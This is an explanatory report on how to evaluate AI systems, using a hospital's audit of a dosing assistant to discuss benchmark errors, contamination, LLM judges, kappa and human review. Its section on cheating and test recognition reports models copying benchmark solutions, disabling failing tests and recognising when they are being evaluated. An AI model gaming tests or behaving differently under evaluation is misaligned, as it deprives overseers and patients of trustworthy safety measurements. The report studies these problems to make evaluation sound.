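OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review followed by a researcher's check found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249 (34.1%). An outside audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. That share is lower partly because OpenAI also counted tasks with tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Broken tasks can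 raise a score as well as lower it. If 200 of the 731 tasks were broken, a model that passed 80.3% must have passed more than 50 broken ones.

Experts also make mistakes when they write benchmark problems. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI updated FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, to address errors in 42% of the problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

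A benchmark of rare failures becomes unreliable with far fewer bad items than a benchmark of programming skill. If the dosing benchmark's answer key gave an outdated maximum dose for 1% of its prompts, ten grades would be unreliable, and the result depends on only six failed answers. Someone should check those six by hand, along with a random sample of the answers that passed.

Public items can also end up in the text on which developers train their models, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI had one of its models question three other models about SWE-bench Verified, over up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of both when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

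Reciting answers is a clear sign of contamination, but a model may also benefit from items it can't recite. A better check is to write new items of the same kind and see whether the score falls. Bean and colleagues note that scores fell on new items like those in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. An auditor could check the hospital's developer in the same way with a few hundred new prompts, though at such a low failure rate only a large drop would show up. Keeping items secret helps prevent contamination, but it also stops outsiders from looking for broken items. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a NIST programme launched in 2026 tests models on data they haven't seen, although it begins with models that interpret images.

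### Choosing the result and choosing the harness

A good benchmark can still mislead if the developer runs it many times and reports only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

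The same trick would work on the dosing claim. An assistant with a true unsafe-answer rate of 1% gives six or fewer unsafe answers in about one of every eight runs of 1,000 prompts. If the developer tried ten fresh sets of 1,000 prompts, it would have about a 75% chance of at least one result that good. Someone reading only the published score couldn't tell that the other nine runs had happened. The auditor has to ask for records of every run or, better, get the developer to commit to a single final run beforehand.

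Whoever runs a benchmark also chooses the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on a single day in September 2026. The foundation uses the first harness for every company's model so that it can compare them like for like. The second includes features that OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps in view.

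The figure a buyer should use depends on what she is buying. The lower one is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, while the higher one may be the better guide to a product that includes OpenAI's features. The hospital is buying a finished assistant, so it should run the benchmark on the assistant as patients will use it, with the same instructions, database and filters. A score for the underlying model alone could be too low, because the filters might stop bad doses, or too high, because a badly written instruction might encourage them.

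### Cheating and recognising the test

Some models score points without doing the task. The ranking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The Network's examples of cheating include looking up answers online and disabling tests that a model's code would fail. Evaluators can cut off internet access where the task doesn't need it, and search the transcripts for signs of cheating. The dosing assistant could also cheat if it can search the web and someone has posted the benchmark there.

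An evaluator who discovers cheating has to decide whether to count those runs as failures, count them as successes or leave them out. The choice can change the headline figure. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol instead of one, and said its figures were not robust.

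Evaluation awareness is harder to detect, because the transcript may look normal. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* by giving models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and a human comparison group reached 0.92. Those models are well over a year old, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

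This experiment measured only whether models could recognise a test, not whether they behaved differently in one. But a model must be able to tell tests from real use to adapt its behaviour to them, so the ability is a reason for doubt. Some evaluators search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. The Network recommends reporting such remarks, but warns that their absence doesn't show the model was unaware, and that measuring unspoken awareness is an open research problem.

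The auditor can make the dosing benchmark harder to recognise as a test by entering questions that patients have asked, spelling mistakes included, through the ordinary chat window. She could also compare the benchmark rate with the rate in a sample of real conversations. If the assistant is much safer on the benchmark, either the model recognises the test or the prompts are too easy, and in both cases the score is a poor guide to patients' experience.

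### Why benchmarks are still worth running

Despite their many faults, benchmarks can give the hospital some evidence about a new assistant before patients use it, when there are no real conversations to study. Running them also takes little computing. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on a powerful AI chip to study 53 models, the equivalent of running one chip for about six weeks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* accepts that such tests can't meet every objective but recommends them particularly to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money.

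The hospital can also repeat the test. Once someone has written and checked the 1,000 prompts, the developer can run them after every update, whereas a panel of pharmacists would take days to convene. The hospital can also give the same prompts to three competing assistants under the same rules, a comparison that each company's own conversations wouldn't allow. The comparison remains valid despite some faults that would make the absolute scores wrong, provided that those faults affect all three assistants equally. An error in the answer key usually affects them equally, but contamination often doesn't.

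Openness may be the best argument for benchmarks. Outsiders could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because anyone could read its public tasks and run the tests. People discovered many of the faults described here by checking published material. A confidential judgement that an assistant "performed well in expert testing" could be as wrong as a faulty benchmark score, but nobody outside would be able to show it.

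A bad score can also be more conclusive than a good one. If the assistant had given 20 unsafe answers, the interval would have been about 1.3% to 3.1%. Once the manager had ruled out broken items and grading errors, she would have good reason to reject the product without waiting for an audit. With six unsafe answers, she needs evidence from real conversations before she can decide.

Someone can still put their name to the score, as long as the statement stays within what the test measured. If the auditor has checked the items and the grading, seen records of all the runs and found no sign of contamination or cheating, she can sign this sentence:

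> "We ran this version of the assistant once on each of the 1,000 attached prompts about medicines, under the settings listed. Our graders used the attached rubric and marked six answers (0.6%) as unsafe. For prompts of the same kind under test conditions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.3% to 1.3%."

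## Using a language model as the judge

The developer has 20,000 logged conversations about medicines from the period its claim covers. These are better evidence of what the assistant tells patients than a benchmark is, but a pharmacist who spent five minutes on each would need almost 1,700 hours, about a working year. The developer uses an LLM judge instead, and it flags 600 conversations as unsafe. That is 3%, and the developer promised less than 1%. The developer says most of the flags are false alarms. It may be right, but nobody can tell without measuring how often the judge is wrong.

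Zheng and colleagues helped establish the practice in 2023 with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, in which language models chose the better of two chatbot answers. According to *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), that work showed that strong judges could come close to people's preferences in general chat but tended to favour answers for their position or length. Matching people's preferences is a weak standard for medical advice, since a patient may well prefer a confident answer that is wrong.

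### Setting up a judge

In Zheng's pairwise set-up, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks one. This suits a developer choosing between two versions of an assistant. It can't measure how often an assistant gives unsafe advice, because both answers may be unsafe.

A judge can also give each answer a score. Tiwari (2026) had two judges score answers from 0 to 100 in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, with a written description of each fifth of the scale. A developer using such scores would have to decide where "unsafe" begins, and conversations near the cut-off could fall on either side of it. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran their judge twice on 200 responses in *Redirected, Not Removed*, a study of stereotyping in seven language models. The judge gave 94% of the responses the same stereotype label both times, and most of the changes were in long answers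 that scored near the cut-off.

Splitting the rubric into separate items leaves less to the judge's discretion. For the dosing claim, the judge could answer these questions about each conversation:

- Did the assistant recommend a dose?
- Would following the advice take the patient outside the limits in the hospital's drug reference?
- Do those limits depend on age, weight or another medicine, and if so, did the assistant ask?

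A fixed rule then turns the answers into a verdict of safe or unsafe, and a pharmacist who disagrees with the verdict can see which item produced it. The judge should also have the relevant page of the drug reference in its prompt, because otherwise it depends on whatever doses appeared in its training data. Han and colleagues similarly gave their judges a correct answer to compare with each answer they graded, so their results may be too optimistic for judges that work without one.

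Finally, several judges can vote as a panel. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) describes the typical version, in which several models choose between two answers and the majority decides. A panel can also vote on whether a single conversation is safe.

### Measuring the judge's mistakes

The developer validates whichever set-up it chooses by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's. It first fixes the judge's model, prompt and rubric. Pharmacists then label a sample of conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the developer adjusts the prompt until the judge agrees with these labels, it needs a fresh labelled sample to measure the judge's error rates, just as it needs fresh benchmark items after tuning the assistant.

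Specificity is the easier of the two rates to measure, because almost any sample of the logs contains plenty of safe conversations. If the pharmacists find 500 safe ones and the judge flags 10 of them, the judge's measured specificity is 98%.

Sensitivity is harder to measure. If about 1% of conversations are unsafe, a random sample of 500 contains only about five, which is too few to estimate how often the judge catches them. The pharmacists need more unsafe conversations, but they can't use only those the judge has flagged, because its sensitivity on those would always be 100%. They could instead look through patients' complaints, which cover only the mistakes patients notice, or write unsafe conversations themselves, though an invented mistake may be more obvious than a real one. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the best collection they can put together.

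A judge sometimes returns no usable verdict. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026), a benchmark of whether models refuse to help with research misconduct, used two judges on 21,600 responses. GPT-5.5 failed to return a valid verdict for 0.5% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 for 4.5%. On the hospital's logs, a 4.5% failure rate would leave 900 conversations without a grade, more than the judge flagged. The developer can't just leave these conversations out, because they may differ from the rest. In *SciIntBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 returned no valid verdict for 7% of responses to the most subtly worded requests and 3% of responses to the most blatant ones.

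### Agreement beyond chance

Published studies of judges mostly report how often the judge agrees with people, rather than its sensitivity and specificity. That percentage can be very misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 1.3% of the hospital's conversations are unsafe, a judge that passed every conversation would agree with the pharmacists 98.7% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *P*ₒ, with the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, *P*ₑ, if each handed out verdicts at random but kept to their own overall share of flags:

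κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, so the judge that passes everything scores 0. If 1.3% of conversations are unsafe, the hospital's judge agrees with the pharmacists on 97.77% of conversations, and chance alone would produce 95.79% agreement. The hospital judge's kappa is about 0.47.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of safe and unsafe conversations. If the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, graded a sample in which half the conversations were unsafe, its kappa would rise from 0.47 to 0.78. On a common scale that Han and colleagues use, that is a change from "moderate" to "substantial" agreement. A developer could therefore raise the judge's reported kappa by changing the sample, without improving the judge.

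Kappa can look just as odd when the graders are people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three law students checked a model's analyses of court cases for four required steps. The students agreed 97% of the time, but their kappa (in a version for three graders) was 0.14, because almost every analysis contained every step and chance alone would have produced nearly as much agreement. The manager should ask for sensitivity and specificity as well as kappa, and for the share of unsafe conversations in the sample used to calculate them.

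Correlation is an even weaker measure. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that follows people's scores closely but always marks 0.3 points lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with people would be 0.95, but its kappa would be only 0.45. They also tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers, each graded by three people. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 of those also agreed with individual graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another, or better. The second test is rather rough because the normal range of agreement between people comes from only three pairs of graders.

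A validation result applies to one judge, one prompt and one rubric. If the developer changes any of them, or the company that supplies the judge updates its model, someone has to measure the error rates again. A new version of the assistant also requires new measurements, because it may make kinds of mistakes that the judge is worse at spotting.

### When judges match people

Judges have recently done best on clear questions with two possible answers. In *SciIntBench*, the judges decided whether a model had helped with misconduct or refused. Three people labelled a sample of about 1,000 responses, and the judges' kappas against the majority label were 0.857 and 0.868. Kappas between the people ranged from 0.852 to 0.894, so on this measure the judges did about as well as another person would have.

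Meguimtsop and colleagues wrote every request in several versions, from blatant to disguised, and the judges' agreement with people varied between them. On the version they call "Covert", the kappas fell below the average, to 0.545 and 0.527, and the judges disagreed with the human majority on more than a fifth of responses. On the "Most Covert" version, the kappas rose to 0.910 and 0.934. The wording of the requests may explain the difference. A typical Covert request asks how to write up an unfinished experiment so that it doesn't weaken the paper, and advice on that could be honest or dishonest. The Most Covert version asks for the missing results themselves, which a model either invents or doesn't. The people also found the Covert responses hard to judge, and were unanimous on only 77% of them.

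Dosing advice can be similarly ambiguous. An assistant might give the adult dose and add that "children may need less", and graders could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as asking the patient's age. If many of the hospital's conversations are like this, an overall kappa from mostly clear cases would overstate how well the judge grades them. The developer should report the judge's error rates separately for difficult groups, such as questions about children.

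Kumar and colleagues also found good agreement between their judge and human labellers. On whether a response contained a stereotype, the judge's kappa with the labellers was 0.79, compared with 0.87 between the two labellers themselves. But this check covered only 150 responses, both labellers were among the study's authors, and the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was also one of the seven models under test.

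### When they don't

Raina and colleagues had three judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) grade a model's analyses of 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Each judge agreed with student graders at least 96% of the time on whether a required step was present, but agreement was easy to reach because nearly every step was. The judges' ratings of how thorough each step was, from 1 to 5, correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). The judges were much more consistent with one another than the students were, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that works for graded scores) of 0.41 compared with 0.09.

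Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker than it looks, because nearly all the students' scores were 4s and 5s, which leaves little variation for a judge to match. The students also agreed so little on exact scores that a standard formula for averaged ratings suggests even a judge that perfectly followed whatever view they shared would have correlated with their average at only about 0.5. The study shows that nobody could use these labels to validate a judge of legal thoroughness, but it doesn't show how much of the judges' disagreement with the students was due to the judges.

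Tiwari's experiment doesn't have this problem. Nine people scored 300 answers, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. The two judges were LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both small enough to run on a local computer. Their scores correlated with the human average at 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, and were about 23 and 10 points too high out of 100. Yet when they scored the same answer three times, LLaMA gave the same score each time for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. A developer who offered repeatability as proof of accuracy could have made either model look like an excellent judge.

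These judges are old and weak by current standards, and the answers came from GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, so the result is weak evidence of how the best models would do. The result matters more to a hospital that wants to keep patients' conversations on its own computers, since the hospital may have to use a small local model.

The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible. The judges did well when they were strong models answering a question with two clear answers, and worse when they were small models or the question asked for a matter of degree. Most questions in the dosing rubric have two clear answers. But none of these four studies tested judges on dosing advice, so the developer can't rely on their kappas and has to validate its own judge.

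### Position, length and self-preference

One systematic error in judges is position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, for example because it comes first. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time, and to distrust any verdict that changes. Similarly, when Han and colleagues had judges score single answers against a reference, they presented the answer and the reference in both orders and averaged the scores.

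Length bias is a preference for longer answers. Tiwari found that it mostly didn't explain the judges' poor results, as the correlation between LLaMA's judgments and people's moved only from 0.275 to 0.265 after allowing for length. Length bias could still affect other judges. In the dosing case, the danger is that the judge misses one wrong number in a long, careful-sounding reply, so the pharmacists could compare its sensitivity on short and long replies.

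Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. In *SciIntBench*, GPT-5.5 counted 0.98 percentage points more refusals than Claude Opus 4.7 among OpenAI's models, and 0.10 points more among Anthropic's. Meguimtsop and colleagues call this weak evidence of self-preference. A difference of one point hardly matters for their purposes, but it could decide the result when testing a claim that fewer than 1% of conversations are unsafe. It is safest to choose a judge from a different company than the assistant's model, and still to measure the judge's errors on this assistant's replies.

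A judge's verdict can also depend on what other information it is shown. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, studied judges that checked whether a program had correctly matched entries in two databases. When the judges could see the program's decision, changing only that decision moved their scores by more than 2 points out of 10 in 53–99% of cases. Some movement is right, because the judges were rating the decision, but they did not reliably score correct decisions higher. The chance that a correct decision got a higher score than an incorrect one ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers hid the decision and asked the model to match the entries itself, the figure for medical terms was 0.93–0.95. The hospital's logs may contain similar clues, such as a note that the developer's filter approved a reply,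 and the developer should remove them before the judge reads the conversation.

Judges can also be fooled by the text they grade, which is one more reason for people to check a sample of the conversations that a judge has passed.

### Why a second judge may not help

Adding more judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each miss 20% of unsafe conversations. If their misses are independent, a majority vote misses about 10%, because at least two judges have to miss the same conversation (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104). If they all miss the same conversations, the vote still misses 20%, and the unanimous verdicts make the result look more certain than it is.

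Real judges are somewhere in between, and Ba and colleagues give reasons to expect a lot of overlap. Different companies' models may share training texts, safety policies and standards of good style. In their tests on five benchmarks, with panels of 5 to 17 judges, the majority was wrong on 19–37% of items.

The Covert responses in *SciIntBench* show how much two judges' errors can overlap. The judges came from different companies and agreed with each other on 92.4% of these responses, but each disagreed with the human majority on 22–23% of those that people had labelled. If the judges agreed equally often on the labelled responses, both disagreed with the human majority on about 19% of them, compared with about 5% if their errors had been independent. Using one judge to check the other would therefore have missed most of the disagreements with people.

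In the hospital's case, an audit firm might rerun the developer's logs through a second company's model and get almost the same list of flags. This agreement would rule out some faults, such as a mistake in the developer's software or a quirk of one model, but it would be poor evidence that the flags are right.

Disagreement within a panel is more useful. Ba and colleagues developed a risk score that needs no human labels. It rises when the panel is split, when a judge's confidence doesn't match what the other judges' verdicts predict, or when verdicts change after someone swaps the answers or rewords the rubric. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the majority was wrong on 23% of all items but only 6% of the half with the lowest risk scores. On LLMBar, a test of how well answers follow instructions, it was wrong on 37% of all items and 24% of the low-risk half. A score like this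 can help the developer decide which conversations people should read first, but even in the low-risk half, too many verdicts are wrong to accept without human review.

### Correcting the count

Once the developer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the flags to the true rate. Let *r* be the true share of unsafe conversations. The judge flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. It also flags some of the safe ones, a share equal to 1 − specificity. The overall flag rate is therefore

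flag rate = *r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (flag rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, an old correction for imperfect measurements that researchers now apply to LLM judges. With a flag rate of 3%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, it gives 0.01/0.78, or about 1.3%. If those figures are exactly right, the 20,000 conversations divide up like this:

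| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe** | 205 | 51 | 256 |
| **Safe** | 395 | 19,349 | 19,744 |
| **Total** | 600 | 19,400 | 20,000 |

The developer was right that most of the flags, about two in three, are false alarms. But the corrected rate is still above 1%, so its claim still doesn't hold.

The figures are not exact, and the uncertainty in specificity matters most here. The specificity estimate comes from 10 false flags in 500 safe conversations, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 96.4% to 98.9%. At 98.9%, the corrected rate is 2.4%. At 96.4%, the expected number of false flags is higher than the total number of flags the judge reported, so the formula gives a negative number and the best estimate is zero. Even though the judge has read 20,000 conversations, the true rate could be anything from 0 to 2.4%.

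Sensitivity matters much less. If it were 70% instead of 80%, the estimate would rise from 1.3% to about 1.5%, and at 90% it would fall to 1.1%. Specificity matters more because almost all the conversations are safe, so each percentage point of error in it adds or removes nearly 200 false flags, about as many as there are correct ones.

Having the judge read more conversations wouldn't narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from the human labels. If the pharmacists labelled ten times as many safe conversations and the judge flagged 100 of those 5,000, the range would shrink to about 0.7–1.7%, which still includes 1%. Pharmacists who read that many conversations may hardly need the judge. If they read 5,000 picked at random and marked 64 as unsafe (1.3%), the confidence interval would be about 1.0–1.6% without any correction.

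Statisticians can get more accurate estimates from the same human labels by combining them with the judge's verdicts. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, allowing only error rates that are plausible given the human labels. This adds a small bias but reduces random variation. The average squared error of their estimates was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version that sorts items by the judge's confidence did up to about 30% better than the best alternative. The gains were largest with few human labels.

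When the human-labelled conversations are a random sample of the logs, any of these methods can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the people's. For the hospital's judge, that correlation is about 0.51, so the variance can fall by at most about 26%. Even unlimited grades from the judge would improve precision only about as much as adding a third more human labels. These methods also assume that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the unlabelled conversations as on the labelled ones, and that people's labels are correct, which they often aren't.

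The judge is more useful for deciding which conversations people should read. The pharmacists could read all 600 flagged conversations in 50 hours, at five minutes each. If they confirmed 200 or more as unsafe, at least 1% of the 20,000 would be unsafe and the claim would be false, however many others the judge had missed. If they confirmed far fewer, they would need to read a random sample of the 19,400 unflagged conversations before anyone could say that the claim held.

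A judge is also useful for detecting change. If it flags 3% of conversations in March and 5% in April, with the same prompt and the same kinds of question, then probably either the assistant has changed or the judge's supplier has updated its model. The developer can detect such a shift overnight, without knowing exactly how many of the flags are right.

### What someone can sign on a judge's evidence

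After this work, an auditor can sign a statement about how well the judge applied the rubric. She can write that this version of the judge, with the attached prompt and rubric, flagged 600 of 20,000 logged conversations. She can add that it caught 80% of the unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones among those that pharmacists had labelled. She may also give the corrected estimate of 1.3% if she prints the range of 0 to 2.4% next to it. She can't confirm or reject the developer's claim of "fewer than 1%" from this evidence.

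Her statement is also limited by the rubric. If the rubric doesn't mention alcohol, the judge can apply it perfectly and still pass a conversation in which the assistant failed to warn a patient about drinking while taking a sedative.

A person or firm has to sign, because a judge can't be held responsible for its verdict. Suppose the judge passes a conversation that gives the wrong dose for a child, and the child falls ill. The family can ask the auditor why she relied on the judge, and her professional body can discipline her if she has no good answer. The judge can't lose a licence or pay damages. It can generate an explanation of its verdict, but Raina and colleagues warn that, for the models they studied, a fluent explanation doesn't guarantee that the stated reasons produced the decision. The supplier may also have replaced the model by then, so nobody can test the version that passed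 the conversation.

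## Having people read the outputs

Using the LLM judge, the auditor estimated that between 0 and 2.4% of conversations were unsafe, a range too wide to settle a claim of "fewer than 1%". To narrow it, she needs people to grade more of the 20,000 logged conversations. People are slow and make mistakes, and seeing a machine's grade can easily sway them, so the value of their grades depends on how she organises the reading.

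### Sample, readers and rubric

The auditor draws the sample herself so the developer can't choose what she sees. She takes all 600 conversations the judge flagged, because most of the unsafe ones are probably among them, and a random 1,000 of the 19,400 it passed. Then she removes the judge's verdicts and shuffles the 1,600 conversations together. A reader given the flagged ones separately would expect to find mistakes there and might skim the rest.

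The readers need enough expertise to notice a wrong dose that nobody has pointed out. A practising pharmacist can do this, but a paid online worker would have to look up every medicine and might not know that two brands contain the same drug.

The pharmacists answer the same questions about each conversation as the judge did, and can consult the hospital's drug reference. Before they start, they try the rubric on about 50 conversations from outside the sample and compare their grades. Any unclear criteria should be settled at this stage, such as whether "children may need less" counts as asking the patient's age. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) warns of criteria drift, in which graders refine their standards as they work, so the same conversation might get a different grade later in the week. If the pharmacists meet a case that the rubric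 doesn't cover, the auditor should write a rule for it and have them regrade any earlier conversations it affects.

### Two readers who don't confer

Two pharmacists grade every conversation without seeing each other's grades. For each conversation, they record the dose the assistant advised, the limit that applies and their verdict. Suppose both mark 190 of the 1,600 conversations unsafe and 1,366 safe. They disagree on the other 44, with one pharmacist marking 20 of them unsafe and the other marking the remaining 24 unsafe. They agree on about 97% of conversations, and their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.88. Real graders can reach this level on a clear question, as the three people who labelled responses for Meguimtsop and colleagues did.

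The pharmacists then go through the 44 disputed conversations together, using their notes. Some disputes will come from slips, such as a misread tablet strength, and will end once one reader points out the mistake. A third pharmacist decides the rest. Suppose 18 of the 44 turn out to be unsafe, which brings the unsafe total to 208.

The auditor keeps the original grades, the reasons for them and the final decisions. She has to calculate kappa from the original grades, because the readers agree on everything after the discussion. With the reasons on file, the developer can contest a particular grade, and another pharmacist can check it years later.

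### Why readers shouldn't see the judge's verdict

Asking the pharmacists to correct mistakes in the judge's verdicts, which might seem quicker, risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when there is evidence against it.

Dratsch and colleagues measured this effect in radiologists, in an experiment that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the product and decided how often it would be wrong, so these figures don't show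 how often real products mislead doctors. But the drops were so large that it would be rash to assume pharmacists are immune to the effect.

Showing readers a language model's suggestions may not save them time. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 paid online workers labelled the themes in excerpts from community discussions, and some of them saw a model's suggestions. Those who did were no faster than the rest, but they felt more confident and adopted many of the suggestions. When the researchers scored the model against these workers' labels, its measured performance rose significantly.

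In the hospital's case, a pharmacist who saw the judge's "safe" label and wrongly accepted it would make the judge look more sensitive than it is and the assistant look safer than it is. The effect may be weaker for doses than for themes, because a dose limit can be looked up while a theme often has several defensible labels, but the radiologists were misled even though the mammograms also had right answers.

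The work each answer requires also affects which answer people choose. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggested readings of emissions figures in company reports. They accepted more wrong suggestions when rejecting one also meant supplying the correction. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, and people sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it. If only an "unsafe" verdict required a note, a tired reader would have a reason to choose "safe", so the pharmacists should also write down the dose and the limit for conversations they judge safe.

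High agreement between readers doesn't rule out this bias. Beck and colleagues point out that people who have seen the same suggestions may agree because they have accepted the same machine errors. A kappa of 0.88 is therefore good evidence only if both pharmacists worked without seeing the verdicts.

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation* proposes instead that experts decide what information matters and a model only looks for it in the outputs. The pharmacists could list the maximum dose of each medicine and the questions the assistant must ask, and a model could then search the logs for matches. The pharmacists would still make the medical judgements, but somebody would have to measure how often the model misses a match.

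### What readers notice that a test misses

Automatic tests check only what someone thought to write a test for. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an AI agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. In 38% of its runs, the code passed all the tests that the projects' developers had written for the task. METR's staff read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none could be added to the project without changes.

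Four of those 15 had passed every test. None of the four came with adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. METR's staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix such a submission. The staff weren't maintainers of the projects (the people who decide which changes to accept), and both projects have unusually high standards.

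In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their code, most of which had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, while others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem.

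METR also measured the maintainers' inconsistency by mixing in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI-written changes by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. The estimate of "about half" already includes this correction. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change, but they knew the changes had passed automatic tests, which may have made them more lenient.

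The studies show that passing an automatic test can mean much less than a user would assume, but neither shows how good today's agents are. The newest model in the second study dates from 2025, and the agents had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after a reviewer's comments. METR itself says that better instructions might fix many of the faults.

Automatic tests can check even less of what matters in a research paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two papers that were not yet public. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

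The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments that anyone could rerun from their code. The authors objected mostly to the reasoning. One agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

AI reviewing tools had identified many of the same faults, but they listed the serious ones among minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the tools would have recognised a good one. The human reviewers were not neutral, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that other experts can form their own view.

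The pharmacists can add the same kind of judgement to the dosing audit. In a count of 208, a painkiller taken an hour early weighs the same as a tenfold overdose for a baby, so the pharmacists should also record how serious each mistake is. They should have space to note problems the rubric doesn't cover, such as a correct dose of a medicine the patient shouldn't be taking. The auditor should report those separately, because adding them to the count would change the definition of "unsafe" after the test began.

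### How often experts disagree

Doctors often disagree about what makes a good answer. For HealthBench, a test of medical AI that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians judged whether replies met written criteria, for example on when to refer an emergency. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The physicians said "met" 77% of the time, and two people guessing at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. The kappa is therefore just under 0.4, less than half that of the two pharmacists.

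In HealthBench's own evaluation, physicians agreed with one another 55–75% of the time, and the LLM judge agreed with them about as often. Because the physicians often disagreed, matching their rate of agreement is a low standard. The result is therefore weak evidence for a developer who wants to argue that its judge is as good as a doctor.

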